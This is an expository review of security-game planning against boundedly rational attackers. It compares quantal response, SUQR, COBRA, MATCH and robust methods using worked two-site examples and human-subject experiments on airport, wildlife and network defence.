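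The score replaces λ × V(s) in the formula. This model is called subjective utility quantal response (SUQR). ARROW, the regret method for wildlife parks, uses it to predict poachers' choices. Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from 33 people who played ten games. With these weights, ten percentage points of extra coverage deter an attacker about as much as a 2.7-point drop in reward.

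On 100 other games, SUQR's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's two payoffs to SUQR's score lowered its figure to 44%.

With these weights, the attacker in the two-site game switches from A to B at c = 0.55 instead of 0.6. The best plan is still about c = 0.37, as it was for λ = 0.76, and the defender averages −0.74. The exact-response plan, c = 0.6, does worse than before because the attacker now chooses B 72% of the time, which gives the defender an average of −6.5. SUQR also violates the assumption behind monotonic maximin that better sites attract at least as many attacks as worse ones. At c = 0.58, A has the higher expected payoff for the attacker, but B has the higher score and so is attacked more often.

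### What a tie is worth

The −4.4 in the two-site game is an instance of a theorem in *Beyond Best Response*. Take an exact-response plan, let T be the set of sites that tie as the attacker's best, and suppose he follows quantal response. As λ grows, the defender's average under this plan approaches the plain average of her payoffs over T. The plan's predicted value is the highest payoff in T, so it overstates the result by

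**gap = (highest payoff in T) − (average payoff over T)**

The proof first bounds the chance that the attacker picks a site outside T. Each of these sites gives him a payoff at least some fixed amount η below the highest, so that chance is at most (n − 1) × e^(−λη), which shrinks to 0 as λ grows. The sites in T give him equal payoffs, so they share the remaining probability equally. In the two-site game, the highest payoff is 0.4 and the average is −4.4, a gap of 4.8.

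A companion theorem shows that if small shifts in the plan can make the predicted site the attacker's strict favourite, the average under the best quantal response plan approaches the exact-response value as λ grows. In the two-site game, this average is 0.26 at λ = 10 and approaches 0.4 as λ grows further. The plan that achieves 0.26 has c = 0.57, only 0.03 away from the plan that averages −4.4.

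The theorem also implies that the defender needs a margin of ln(r)/λ to make one site r times as likely to attract an attack as another. Against an attacker with λ = 0.76, a ratio of 30 to 1 takes a margin of about 4.5. This weakens the usual defence of the exact-response plan, which assumes that the defender can break the tie with a tiny shift.

### Testing the theorem on computer networks

*Beyond Best Response* tests these ideas in games about cyber deception. The defender puts a decoy, called a honeypot, on one node of a network, and the attacker chooses a node to attack. The attacker knows how likely each node is to hold the decoy, but not where it is. The smaller network has eight nodes with real software vulnerabilities, five in computer systems and three in physical devices. The larger has 16 because it adds copies such as backup servers and paired gateways. The researchers derived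 payoffs for each network from two versions of a public scoring system for vulnerabilities, which makes four games.

Identical copies create ties, and the optimiser creates more ties. The table compares the two 16-node games. Its last column gives the average under the quantal response plan for λ = 2 when the true λ is 2.

| Scoring version | Tied nodes | Exact-response plan, predicted | Exact-response plan, actual | Quantal response plan |
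|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 5 | −76.92 | −77.45 | −77.28 |
| Older | 9 | −63.09 | about −80 | −65.51 |

With the newer scores, the defender's payoffs at the tied nodes differ by only 1.3 points, so the attacker's choice among them matters little. With the older scores, the payoffs range from −63.1 to −91.7, and the exact-response plan falls about 17 points short of its predicted payoff.

The researchers then tested what happens if the defender has λ wrong. They computed plans for six assumed values between 0.5 and 50 and tested each plan against attackers whose true λ took each of the same six values. The quantal response plan did better than the exact-response plan in all 36 comparisons in each game, 144 in total. In the 16-node game with newer scores, it did better by 0.03 to 0.49 points, with a mean of 0.19.

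The quantal response plan won all 144 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons involve only four exact-response plans and every attacker splits ties evenly, which hurts those plans. In 24 of the comparisons the assumed λ equals the true one, so the quantal response plan could lose only through a solver error. The other 120 are more informative, because the plan kept its advantage even when the assumed λ was badly wrong.

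The more demanding test used attackers who don't follow quantal response. In the 16-node game with newer scores and slightly different costs, the researchers kept the plan for λ = 2 fixed and ran it against 18 attackers. It did better than the exact-response plan against 12 of them, including attackers with normally distributed errors and attackers who accept any node within 0.5 of the best. Its largest advantage, 1.08 points, came against an attacker of this last kind who picked the node that was worst for the defender.

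It scored 0.12 to 0.24 points lower than the exact-response plan against four attackers who concentrate on one node. Three of them play a best response most of the time and otherwise choose at random. The fourth attacks the node that would be best if the decoy were equally likely to be anywhere. That happened to be the attack assumed in the exact-response plan, so that plan earned exactly its predicted value. These losses are small because the two plans cover nearly the same nodes. The loss is larger in the two-site game, where the plan for λ = 0.76 gives the defender 0.9 less than the exact-response plan if the attacker always chooses A.

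Counterintuitively, a moderately confused attacker does more damage in the eight-node game with newer scores than either a careless or a flawless one. The defender's best average is −47.3 at λ = 0.1, falls to −51.2 at λ = 0.5, then climbs towards −48.9 as λ grows. The two-site game has a similar dip. When the attacker chooses at random, coverage doesn't affect his choice, so the defender keeps the patrol at A and gets −4. As λ grows, her best average falls to −4.4 at λ = 1/48 and then starts to rise.

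### How 0.19 points became 46% to 175%

The abstract of *Beyond Best Response* reports gains of 46% to 175%, which are hard to reconcile with a mean gain of 0.19 on a payoff of about −77.4, or roughly 0.25%. Even in the game with older scores, the difference between −65.5 and −80 is about 18%.

The percentages come from separate tests on 25 versions of the 16-node game with different rewards, penalties and costs. For each version, the researchers averaged each plan's payoff over four values of λ, then divided the difference between the two averages by the exact-response plan's average. They rescaled the payoffs separately for each version and don't report the resulting averages. The standard settings appear to be among the 25, with a gain of at least 77%, but in the main experiment the gain under those settings was a fraction of a percent, or less than 20% with the older scores.

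Such percentages depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. In the two-site game, the plan for λ = 0.76 averages −0.76 and the exact-response plan −4.4, a gain of 3.64 points or 83%. Adding 5 to all the defender's payoffs would change neither her choice of plan nor the attacker's behaviour, but the averages would become 4.24 and 0.6, and the same 3.64 points would be a gain of about 600%. The gains in points are the better guide, and they range from negligible to large depending on how much the defender's payoffs differ between the tied sites.

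### When λ itself is uncertain

A defender who doesn't trust any single λ can average over several values or plan for the worst of them. *Beyond Best Response* tries both in the 16-node game with newer scores, and neither changes the payoff much. Over the six values of λ, both plans have a mean payoff of −77.22, compared with −77.25 for the plan that assumes λ = 2. The worst-case plan's lowest payoff is 0.01 below the λ = 2 plan's, probably because the solver maximised a smoothed version of the minimum.

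The choice matters more in the two-site game. For any c below 0.6, a lower λ means more attacks on B, so the worst λ in a range is the lowest one. If the defender thinks λ lies between 0.25 and 2, the worst-case plan is the plan for 0.25. If she allows for every λ down to 0, the worst-case plan is the exact-response plan, c = 0.6, with a guarantee of −4.4, which is also the monotonic maximin result. The worst-case plan therefore depends heavily on whether she can rule out an attacker who chooses nearly at random.

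*Distributionally robust* planning is a compromise between planning for the average and planning for the worst case. The defender considers a set of probability distributions, not just one, and chooses the plan with the best average result under the least favourable distribution in the set. *Computing the Optimal Distributionally-Robust Strategy to Commit To* (Ananthanarayanan and Kroer, 2022) applies the idea to leader–follower games. Sinha describes the method as protecting the leader when the follower's utility model is in doubt.

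Suppose attackers in the two-site game are either careless, with λ = 0.25, or careful, with λ = 2.

| What the defender assumes | Coverage of A | Average, careless attacker | Average, careful attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of attackers are careless | 0.45 | −2.98 | −0.22 |
| Between 20% and 40% are careless | 0.40 | −2.66 | −0.40 |
| Either kind may come, with unknown odds | 0.18 | −2.05 | −1.30 |

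In the second row, the least favourable distribution has 40% careless attackers, so the defender plans for that share and averages at least −1.3 as long as the true share is within her range. She needs only a range rather than an exact probability, and she loses less than she would by planning for careless attackers alone.

Richer models such as SUQR have several weights that could be estimated wrongly. *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* uses intervals for the behavioural model's parameters, because real attack data are often too scarce to estimate them precisely, and computes an approximate plan for the worst case within those intervals.

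### Attackers who dislike risk

A risk-averse attacker's choices differ from the standard prediction in a consistent direction, though they aren't mistakes. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) cites studies that found terrorist groups, including Al Qaeda, averse to risk. The planners, who have limited resources, are risk-averse, but the people who carry out the attacks may not be.

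They illustrate the danger with one patrol and two sites:

| Site | Attacker, no patrol | Attacker, patrol | Defender, no patrol | Defender, patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −1 | x | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The exact-response plan covers site 1 with probability 0.4 and site 2 with probability 0.6, giving the attacker an expected payoff of 0.2 at each. A risk-averse attacker prefers site 1, where he succeeds 60% of the time instead of 40%. The defender then gets 0.4 + 0.6x, where x is her payoff when an attack on site 1 succeeds, and this can be arbitrarily bad if x is very negative. Always guarding site 1 would have limited her loss to 1.

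The defender rarely knows how risk-averse the attacker is. Qian and colleagues therefore allow for any attacker who prefers more points to fewer and values each extra point no more than the one before. A site is a possible target if it is the best choice for at least one such attacker, which the defender can check with a linear program. She then plans for whichever possible target would be worst for her.

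In the two-site game, the hardest case is an attacker for whom a payoff of 6 is worth hardly more than 4. At c = 0.6 he values A at about −0.8 and B at 0, so he attacks B and the defender gets −9.2. Every risk-averse attacker prefers A if c is at most 5/9 (about 0.556). The defender can therefore guarantee 0.22 against any degree of risk aversion, giving up only 0.18 of the exact-response value. This doesn't protect against other errors, because a risk-neutral attacker then prefers A by only 0.9.

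Separate payoff ranges are a clumsy substitute here because they let each payoff vary independently, ignoring the link between them. Suppose one site gives the attacker 1 if the attack succeeds and −2 if it fails, another gives 2 and −1, and each has coverage of 0.5. An attacker who prefers higher payoffs will choose the second site, but if each payoff could vary by 1 in either direction, both sites would be possible targets.

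Qian and colleagues' algorithm, BeRRA, runs a binary search on the guarantee γ. For each γ, it first gives every site just enough coverage for the defender to get γ if that site is attacked, and finds the sites that some risk-averse attacker might target under that plan. It then lowers the coverage of each remaining site until any further cut would make that site a possible target too. If the available patrols can provide the total coverage, γ is achievable. BeRRA solved games with 50 sites in about two minutes. In random games, its plans beat the exact-response, maximin and payoff-range plans in the worst case, which BeRRA is guaranteed to do because it optimizes for that case. They also did better when the attacker picked at random among the possible targets. In a zero-sum game the robust plan is the maximin plan, so risk aversion needs no special treatment.

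In *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games*, Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues also consider attackers whose aversion to risk is unknown, but minimise the largest regret because they find the worst-case approach too conservative. In their game, the defender disguises the machines on a network, and an attack can fail if the attacker misidentifies a machine.

Sinha instead gives each player a known degree of risk aversion. The attacker may then spread his attacks to hedge rather than by mistake, and his response can change gradually with the coverage, as under quantal response. This makes sense for a poacher who sets many snares, but less so for a terrorist who attacks once, because choosing a single target at random doesn't spread the risk.

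Sinha's experiment used 1,592 location records from GPS-collared elephants in Lobéké, grouped into ten sites. The plans were based on the first 70% of the records and tested on the rest. Plans that allowed for poachers' risk aversion did essentially no worse than plans that ignored it. The clearest gains came when each of two patrols guarded a single site and the poacher was strongly averse to risk. When the patrols could visit up to seven sites between them, the gains were close to zero. Because the poachers were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how risk-averse real poachers are.

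### Modelling mistakes or bounding them

In the two-site game, modelling the attacker's mistakes and bounding them can lead to the same plan. The plan for λ = 0.76, which has a margin of 4.5, is identical to the ε-robust plan for ε = 4.5 and to MATCH's plan for β = 1.8. The model gives a reason for choosing a particular ε or β, which would otherwise be missing. Nguyen and colleagues used SUQR this way to set β. They computed MATCH's plan for 100 values of β between 0 and 5 and kept the one that did best on average against the predicted attacker.

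With more sites, a hard limit on the attacker's mistakes can leave the defender exposed to attacks outside that limit. In one of Yang and colleagues' eight-door games, one door offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10. COBRA left it out of the near-best set and covered it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of the players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 on each unopposed attack. Quantal response gives every door some chance of attack, so the planner at least takes that loss into account.

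Bounding also doesn't let the defender take advantage of mistakes that help her. Thakoor and colleagues point out that in zero-sum and similar games, COBRA and MATCH reduce to the maximin plan, while a model of the mistakes could let the defender do better.

The main danger of this kind of modelling is that λ accounts for the attacker's errors but not the defender's. Suppose he is very careful, with λ = 10, and she knows it, so she sets c = 0.57 and expects an average payoff of 0.26. If an unpatrolled B is actually worth 6 to him, not the 4 she assumed, he attacks B 99% of the time and she averages −9.1. Under the plan for λ = 0.76, she would have averaged −0.5. A defender who is unsure of the payoffs should therefore plan for a lower λ than the attacker's carelessness alone would justify, or combine the model with payoff ranges.

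In experiments with people, MATCH beat plans based on plain quantal response, but plans based on SUQR then beat MATCH, so the results don't show that either approach is better overall. A good model of the attacker seems to help, but a mediocre one can do worse than a simple bound. For rare attacks such as terrorism, the defender has to estimate λ or the SUQR weights from people playing online for small bonuses, so a limit based on her own payoff and coverage errors may be easier to justify.

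## Testing the plans against human players

A simulated attacker makes only the mistakes its designer assumes, so to find out which mistakes people make, a group at the University of Southern California (USC) and its partners had over a thousand people play the attacker in experiments published between 2010 and 2013. Nearly all the experiments used the same game, modelled on the terminals at LAX. Three guards protect eight doors, and the player, who can see both sides' payoffs at every door, picks one to open. The researchers scored each plan by the defender's expected payoff at the doors people picked, so the score didn't depend on where the guards happened to be standing.

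### COBRA against the exact-response plan

In 2010 Pita and colleagues tested COBRA, which guards against near-best responses and can also allow for attackers' bias towards assuming equal odds. They recruited 218 engineering students at USC, who played 2,960 games in all. Each student started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents per point. Before choosing a door, a player saw no patrols, 5 rounds, 20 rounds, or the exact coverage of every door. Forty people played each combination of plan, payoffs and observation level. COBRA's tolerance ε was always 2.5.

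The researchers designed three of the four payoff structures so that small mistakes by the attacker would badly hurt a defender using the exact-response plan. The fourth was zero-sum, where guarding against near-best responses changes nothing. COBRA's gains in the other three may therefore be larger than in a typical game.

In structure one, with the exact coverage on display, the difference was large:

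| Plan | Predicted payoff | Players who chose a door worth at least that to the defender | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-response | 0.39 | 12.5% | −2.19 |
| COBRA, α = 0.37 | −0.30 | 95% | −0.33 |

Only 5 of the 40 players chose the one door that the exact-response plan predicted. COBRA's plan had a lower predicted payoff for the defender, but five of its doors gave the defender about −0.30, and 38 players chose one of those five.

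The result was reversed in structure three. When players could see the exact coverage, the exact-response plan did significantly better than every other plan in the original experiment. Only a quarter of the players chose the door the plan assumed they would, but their mistakes hurt the defender less, and she averaged −1.5. COBRA's plan for fully informed attackers guaranteed only −1.66 against near-best responses, so protecting against mistakes lowered the defender's reward by more than the mistakes themselves did.

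### How the choice of α affected the result

In theory, COBRA's α should fall from 1 for players who have seen nothing to 0 for those who know the exact coverage. To choose α for players who had seen 5 or 20 rounds, Pita and colleagues ran trials in structures one and two. They set α higher the more closely these players' results resembled those of players who had seen nothing. This gave 0.37 for five rounds and 0.03 for twenty in structure one, and 0.54 and 0.41 in structure two. In structures three and four, they assumed 0.75 for five rounds and 0.25 for twenty.

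Pita and colleagues also ran a version of COBRA that kept the five-round α at every level of observation, and expected it to do badly when players had seen more. That version produced the −0.33. In structures one and two, it beat the version with the theoretically correct α, even against players who knew the exact coverage. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle with a plan that spreads the guards very evenly. A moderate α concentrates the guards somewhat, which may make the plan easier to understand and the players easier to predict.

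In structure three, however, the same version used α = 0.75 and did worse than the exact-response plan. The researchers then tried α = 0.5 on 40 new players, and the plan averaged −1.35, slightly better than the exact-response plan's −1.5. They chose 0.5 after seeing the first results and report no significance test for the comparison. In further trials, intermediate values of α did better in the three general-sum structures, and α = 0 did better in the zero-sum one. A police force can't tune α this way because it can't run trials with terrorists.

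The evidence for the bias itself is clearer from players who had seen no patrols. Their choices couldn't depend on the plan, so Pita and colleagues could score every α against the same 40 choices. The defender's average rose with α in all four structures. In structure two, it rose from −1.46 at α = 0 to 0.70 at α = 1. But this result applies only to an attacker who hasn't watched any patrols.

### Quantal response against COBRA

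Yang and colleagues next tested whether a plan that assigns a probability to each mistake would do better than COBRA's fixed tolerance. They published the study in 2011 and an extended version in 2013. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them the exact coverage of every door. Between 80 and 91 people played each game. They received 50 cents plus 1 cent per point, and learned their results only at the end.

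To get a wider range of games, Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 random payoff structures, sorted them into four groups by their features and took one from each. They also reused the three general-sum structures from the COBRA experiment. All three belonged to the same group, so the earlier experiment had covered only a narrow range of games.

The quantal response plan for λ = 0.76 did significantly better than the maximin plan in all seven structures and better than the exact-response plan in six. It beat COBRA in five, though one of those wins was significant only at the 10% level, and roughly tied with it in the other two. The quantal plans also generally did better than plans based on *prospect theory*, a psychological theory in which people overweight small probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.

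Players chose the attacker's best door only about a third of the time. About 65% of their choices fell within COBRA's near-best set. Quantal response has the same most likely door as the exact-response model, so it was no better at predicting the single most likely attack. It was much better at predicting the spread of the remaining choices over the other doors, and Yang and colleagues attribute its success to this.

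Quantal response had an advantage in tuning. Besides 0.76, the researchers tried λ = 0.55, which they had fitted to other players' choices in the same seven payoff structures. Both values did well, so the result didn't depend on getting λ exactly right. COBRA's settings followed the earlier paper's rules of thumb and weren't fitted to the new players.

A follow-up with 80 players revealed a weakness in the quantal model. People favored the least guarded door more than its expected payoff justified. In two new payoff structures where the defender would lose many points if that door was attacked, more than 10% of players chose it under the quantal plans. Yang and colleagues computed another plan that accounted for this preference and guarded the door more heavily. No player then chose the door, and the defender did significantly better. In two other structures, where the defender would lose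 only 1 point from an attack on that door, the change made no significant difference.

### MATCH against quantal response

In 2012 Pita and colleagues replied with MATCH, a method that limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake in proportion to the attacker's loss. They argued that tests on ten or fewer payoff structures could easily favour the wrong method, so they used 104. On Mechanical Turk, 363 players played 8,823 games. Players received $1.50 plus 15 cents a point, although only a small sample of each person's games counted towards the bonus. The researchers discarded the results of anyone who failed to choose the obviously best door in two check games.

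The first four structures came from the quantal response study, and MATCH did significantly better in two of them, with no significant difference in the other two. The two methods produced similar plans there, so Pita and colleagues generated 1,000 more structures and selected 100 for which the methods' plans ranged from almost identical to very different. They set β to 1 and λ to 0.75. MATCH did significantly better in 42 games and quantal response in 6, while 52 showed no significant difference. If the plans had been equally good, chance would have produced about five significant results, split between the two methods.

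The result shows that quantal response's earlier win over COBRA didn't extend to every robust method. But 42% isn't an estimate of how often MATCH would win in random games, because the researchers deliberately included games with large differences between the plans, and such games are uncommon at random.

Pita and colleagues also tested whether people's choices could plausibly have come from the probabilities that quantal response predicted, and rejected the model in 83 of the 100 games.

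| Fit of the quantal model | MATCH better | No significant difference | Quantal response better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| Not rejected | 2 | 12 | 3 |

They concluded that even a decent model of the attacker may not be enough to beat MATCH. The table also supports the narrower conclusion that nearly all of MATCH's wins came where the model had failed. Where it hadn't clearly failed, neither method had much advantage. The fit test is rough, however, because only 25 to 42 people played each game and their choices were spread over eight doors.

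In the two-site game, a robust plan can do better than a quantal plan built for the wrong λ. MATCH with β = 1 covers A with probability 0.23, and the quantal plan for λ = 0.76 covers it with probability 0.37. If λ is 0.76, MATCH's wider margin hurts the defender, who averages −1.10 rather than the quantal plan's −0.76. If attackers are more careless and λ is 0.25, the margin helps her, and she averages −2.1 rather than −2.5.

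To give quantal response a better chance, Pita and colleagues refitted λ separately for 15 of the structures, using the choices people had already made in each. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, with 11 below 0.75. When 41 new people played these games, MATCH still did significantly better in 8, and there was no significant difference in the other 7. The fit test rejected the refitted model in all 15.

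This is strong evidence against plain quantal response, because a real planner could rarely tune λ so closely to one game. But all 15 structures came from the 42 that MATCH had already won, so we can't tell from the retest how refitting would have changed the result across all 100, including the 52 undecided games. MATCH's lead would probably have shrunk somewhat in a retest even without refitting, because past wins usually include some lucky ones.

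### SUQR against MATCH

In 2013 Nguyen and colleagues defended modelling the attacker, but with a different model, SUQR. They fitted its weights to choices from the MATCH study and used the fitted model in new experiments, in which 547 people played 11,102 games.

The new experiments used 22 payoff structures, two for each of 11 levels of conflict between the players' interests. In each pair, one structure made the competing plans as different as possible, and the other made them differ by a typical amount. At least 45 people on Mechanical Turk played each game, and the same people played against both plans in a comparison.

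The researchers also made three improved versions of MATCH. One used SUQR's scores to measure the attacker's loss from a mistake, another used SUQR's predictions to choose β instead of fixing it at 1, and the third combined both changes. The table counts statistically significant wins for SUQR and MATCH, and includes later tests with intelligence experts and larger games.

| Players and game | Version of MATCH | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
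|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online players, 8 doors | Original | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online players, 8 doors | With SUQR's scores | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online players, 8 doors | With tuned β | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online players, 8 doors | With both | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 doors | Original | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online players, 24 doors | Original | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online players, 24 doors, SUQR refitted | Original | 11 | 10 | 1 |

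The first row reverses the 2012 result, but the fourth row shows that much of SUQR's advantage came from information that MATCH could also use. With both improvements, MATCH beat its original version in 8 games and lost in 1, and it performed nearly as well as SUQR. The experiments are therefore good evidence that it helps to learn what attackers respond to, but only weak evidence that modelling attackers' mistakes works better than bounding them once both methods have that information.

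Nguyen and colleagues still preferred SUQR, partly because tuning β can take a lot of computation in large games. That is a reasonable practical argument, but it doesn't mean SUQR protects the defender better when the fitted weights are wrong.

### Intelligence experts and larger games

Students and online workers may be poor stand-ins for terrorists, so Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. These experts were somewhat more careful than the online players. They had a higher expected payoff in 34 of 44 games, and fitting plain quantal response to their choices gave λ = 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online players.

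The experts still didn't choose as the exact-response plan assumes. SUQR gave the defender a higher average payoff than that plan in all 22 payoff structures, and the difference was significant in 19. This is some of the best laboratory evidence against the exact-response plan, because the researchers had fitted SUQR to online players and did not adjust it for the experts.

Against MATCH, SUQR had the higher average in only 11 of the 22 structures. Six of those differences were statistically significant, compared with three in MATCH's favor. With so few experts, the comparison could easily have missed real differences, but it gives a planner little reason to prefer SUQR to MATCH against this kind of attacker. Refitting SUQR's three weights to the experts' choices changed all of them, though coverage remained the most important factor. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't get enough access to the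 experts to test a plan based on the new weights.

They could do this with online players in a larger game, which had 24 doors and nine guards. With the original weights, SUQR had 8 significant wins and MATCH had 3. After the weights were refitted to 388 choices from the larger games, SUQR had 11 significant wins and 1 loss. Data from the setting where the model is used evidently helps, and wildlife parks or transit police may be able to collect it.

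### Games with several moves

Each attack in the eight-door game is a single choice, but in *Sequential Stackelberg Games with bounded rationality*, Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2023) tested the bias towards equal odds in games where the attacker moves through a network for five steps and tries to reach a target without meeting a patrol. Student volunteers at the Warsaw University of Technology played the games and competed for places on a leaderboard. Each had 15 minutes to study the patrol probabilities before a game, then up to 90 seconds for each move.

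The researchers compared the exact-response plan with two plans that assume the bias, one in full and one in a simplified form that is easier to calculate. Over 16 games and 1,056 rounds, the defender averaged −0.137 with the exact-response plan, −0.106 with the full version of the bias and −0.110 with the simplified one. Neither improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.187 and 0.176). Karwowski and colleagues nevertheless take the results as confirmation that the bias exists and that a defender can exploit it. The averages support both claims, but too weakly to confirm them. Players also chose how often to play, from once to more than 80 times, so a few frequent players may have had a large influence on the results.

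Abbasi, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, studied repeated choices by attackers who look for opportunities as they go, as a thief on a metro might. In their game, 167 Mechanical Turk players travelled between six stations collecting stars while two officers patrolled. Meeting an officer lost a player time but no stars. Players knew how often officers were at each station on average, but not their exact pattern of movement. They earned $1 plus 1 cent per star.

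This experiment tested how well models predicted where players would go next, not how well patrol plans worked. The typical error in the predicted probabilities was 0.196 for the model that assumed a perfectly rational attacker, 0.187 for quantal response and 0.175 for a simple version of SUQR. The best model, which also allowed for people misjudging probabilities and comparing each station's reward with their current station's, had an error of 0.164. SUQR therefore kept its advantage over quantal response on a different task, but all the models left much of the players' behaviour unexplained.

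Players treated coverage below about 13% as lower than it was and coverage above that as higher, which is the opposite of what prospect theory usually predicts. A planner who relied on the standard theory could adjust coverage in the wrong direction. Players saw coverage as numbers and red bars, so the pattern might differ for an attacker who has to estimate it by watching.

More recent work on repeated games doesn't settle how attackers respond to a robust plan over time. Karwowski and colleagues mention SHARP, a method for repeated patrol games that accounts for past results and how similar the conditions are. In an experiment in *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 Mechanical Turk workers with jobs in software and IT each played 40 rounds defending a cloud network against an automated attacker, so the results concern human defenders rather than human attackers.

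### Small stakes and rare losses

The experiments gave players only a modest reason to think carefully. Online players who earned 1 cent a point would lose an average of 2.5 cents by choosing a door worth 2.5 points less than the best one. Students in the COBRA experiment would have lost 37.5 cents for the same choice, and their λ was higher (0.76, compared with 0.55 for those online players). The groups and games also differed, so this doesn't prove that higher stakes made people more careful. Someone who spends months planning an attack might make fewer careless choices, but could still misread the patrols or value the targets in ways the defender doesn't expect.

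Most of the experiments also did not test the effect of limited observation. The eight-door games showed players the exact coverage, except in the COBRA tests where players saw 0, 5 or 20 rounds of patrols. A margin that was wide enough for players who knew the coverage may be too narrow for an attacker who has to estimate it from a few weeks of patrols.

Average payoffs can also hide rare, large losses. In the quantal response experiments, the maximin plan lost on average but had the best worst result in six of the seven structures, counting only the doors people chose. The quantal plans usually had a better worst result than COBRA, and the exact-response plan's worst result was among the lowest. Choosing by the average may be reasonable for a defender who can survive occasional large losses, but other defenders should also consider the worst result.

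Small experiments may miss those losses. Suppose the defender in the two-site game chooses c = 0.4 and 2% of attackers would choose B. In a test with 40 people, there is a 45% chance that nobody attacks B, in which case the defender's average would be −0.4 instead of the true −0.6. If her payoffs at B were −1,000 and −998, the true average would be about −20, but her average in the test would still be −0.4 if nobody attacked B.

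Some statistical tests can hide rare attacks that do serious damage. For players who had seen some patrols or knew the exact coverage, Pita and colleagues compared COBRA with other plans using a test that removes the highest and lowest 20% of results. This makes the test less sensitive to extreme values, which helps when comparing typical performance. But if 15% of players had found an unguarded door worth −5 to the defender, the trimmed average would have excluded all of those attacks. Before adopting a plan that did well in such a test, a planner should calculate the defender's payoff at every site, including those that no player chose.

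## Learning the response from past attacks

The behavior of laboratory players can only suggest how a particular attacker will respond, but when attacks recur, the attacker's own choices are evidence. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, point out that poachers attack often and so leave far more data than terrorists do, though they watch the patrols less carefully before each attack. A defender who faces frequent attacks can try a plan, see which site the attacker chooses, and adjust.

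### Finding the switching point by trial

In 2009 Letchford and colleagues proposed a method for learning the best plan without an estimate of the attacker's payoffs. Each time the defender tries a plan, she learns the attacker's best response to it. If the attacker chooses different sites under two plans, he must switch somewhere between them, and the defender can narrow down that point by repeatedly trying the midpoint.

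Suppose the defender in the two-site game knows only that the attacker prefers A at c = 0 and B at c = 1.

| Trial | Coverage of A | Site attacked | Defender's payoff | Switching point lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 0 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | B | −9.5 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | B | −9.25 | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | A | 0.25 | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | A | 0.38 | 0.5938 and 0.625 |
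| 6 | 0.6094 | B | −9.22 | 0.5938 and 0.6094 |
| 7 | 0.6016 | B | −9.20 | 0.5938 and 0.6016 |
| 8 | 0.5977 | A | 0.39 | 0.5977 and 0.6016 |

After eight trials she can use c = 0.5977 and get 0.39, almost the exact-response value of 0.4. If she also knows that his payoffs are whole numbers between −10 and 10, she can find the switching point exactly. The switching point must be a fraction with a denominator of at most 40, and two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/1,560 apart. After eleven trials the remaining interval is 1/2,048 wide, so it can contain only one such fraction, 3/5.

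### How many trials larger games need

With more sites, the switching points form boundaries in several dimensions, and the defender needs several searches to locate each one. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) notes that the 2009 method may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with both the number of leader actions and the precision of the payoffs. Peng and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on precision in 2019, but they assumed that an indifferent follower would choose whichever action the algorithm needed.

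Bacchiocchi and colleagues drop that assumption by testing plans slightly inside each region instead of on its boundary. With m leader actions, n responses, payoffs of L bits and a failure probability of ζ, their method needs a number of trials of the order of

**n² × [m⁷ × L × log(1/ζ) + (m + n)! / (m! × n!)]**

with some logarithmic factors left out. This is polynomial if either m or n stays fixed. Peng and colleagues had proved that no method can avoid exponential growth when both increase.

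Security games are easier because the attacker cares only about coverage, not about which of the many possible schedules produces it. In *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia explain their 2014 result that the number of trials can be polynomial in the number of sites and grow only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. For each site, their method searches for the best plan that still draws an attack there, without mapping the boundaries. Each trial shows only whether a given plan draws an attack to that site.

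To start that search, the defender needs a plan that draws an attack on the site, which random plans might almost never do. Blum and colleagues therefore optimise only over sites the attacker has already chosen and leave the rest unguarded. If he then attacks a new site, the defender can use the plan that drew the attack to start her search for that site. Any site he never attacks, even when it is unguarded, doesn't need a patrol.

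A polynomial number of attacks can still be large. The search for one site takes on the order of n^4.5 trials, or about 11,600 for eight sites, before constants and logarithmic factors. At one attack a day, that would take over 30 years.

### Whether the defender can afford the failures

The argument for learning is that the defender keeps the value that robust planning gives up. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes plans based on payoff ranges or probabilities as weaker than learned plans, although an attacker can't manipulate them. In the two-site game, the ε-robust plan for ε = 2 guarantees the defender 0, while the learned plan gets 0.39.

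But the defender lost a total of 36.2 over the eight trials, which included four attacks on B. She needs 101 rounds, counting the trials, to overtake a defender who used c = 0.5 throughout. She can do better by approaching the switching point from the safe side. If she tries 0.53, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62 in turn, only the last draws an attack on B, and she can then return to 0.59 and break even after 28 rounds. If her payoffs at B were −1,000 and −998, she would need almost 2,800 rounds to make up for that one attack, or more than 50 years if attacks were weekly.

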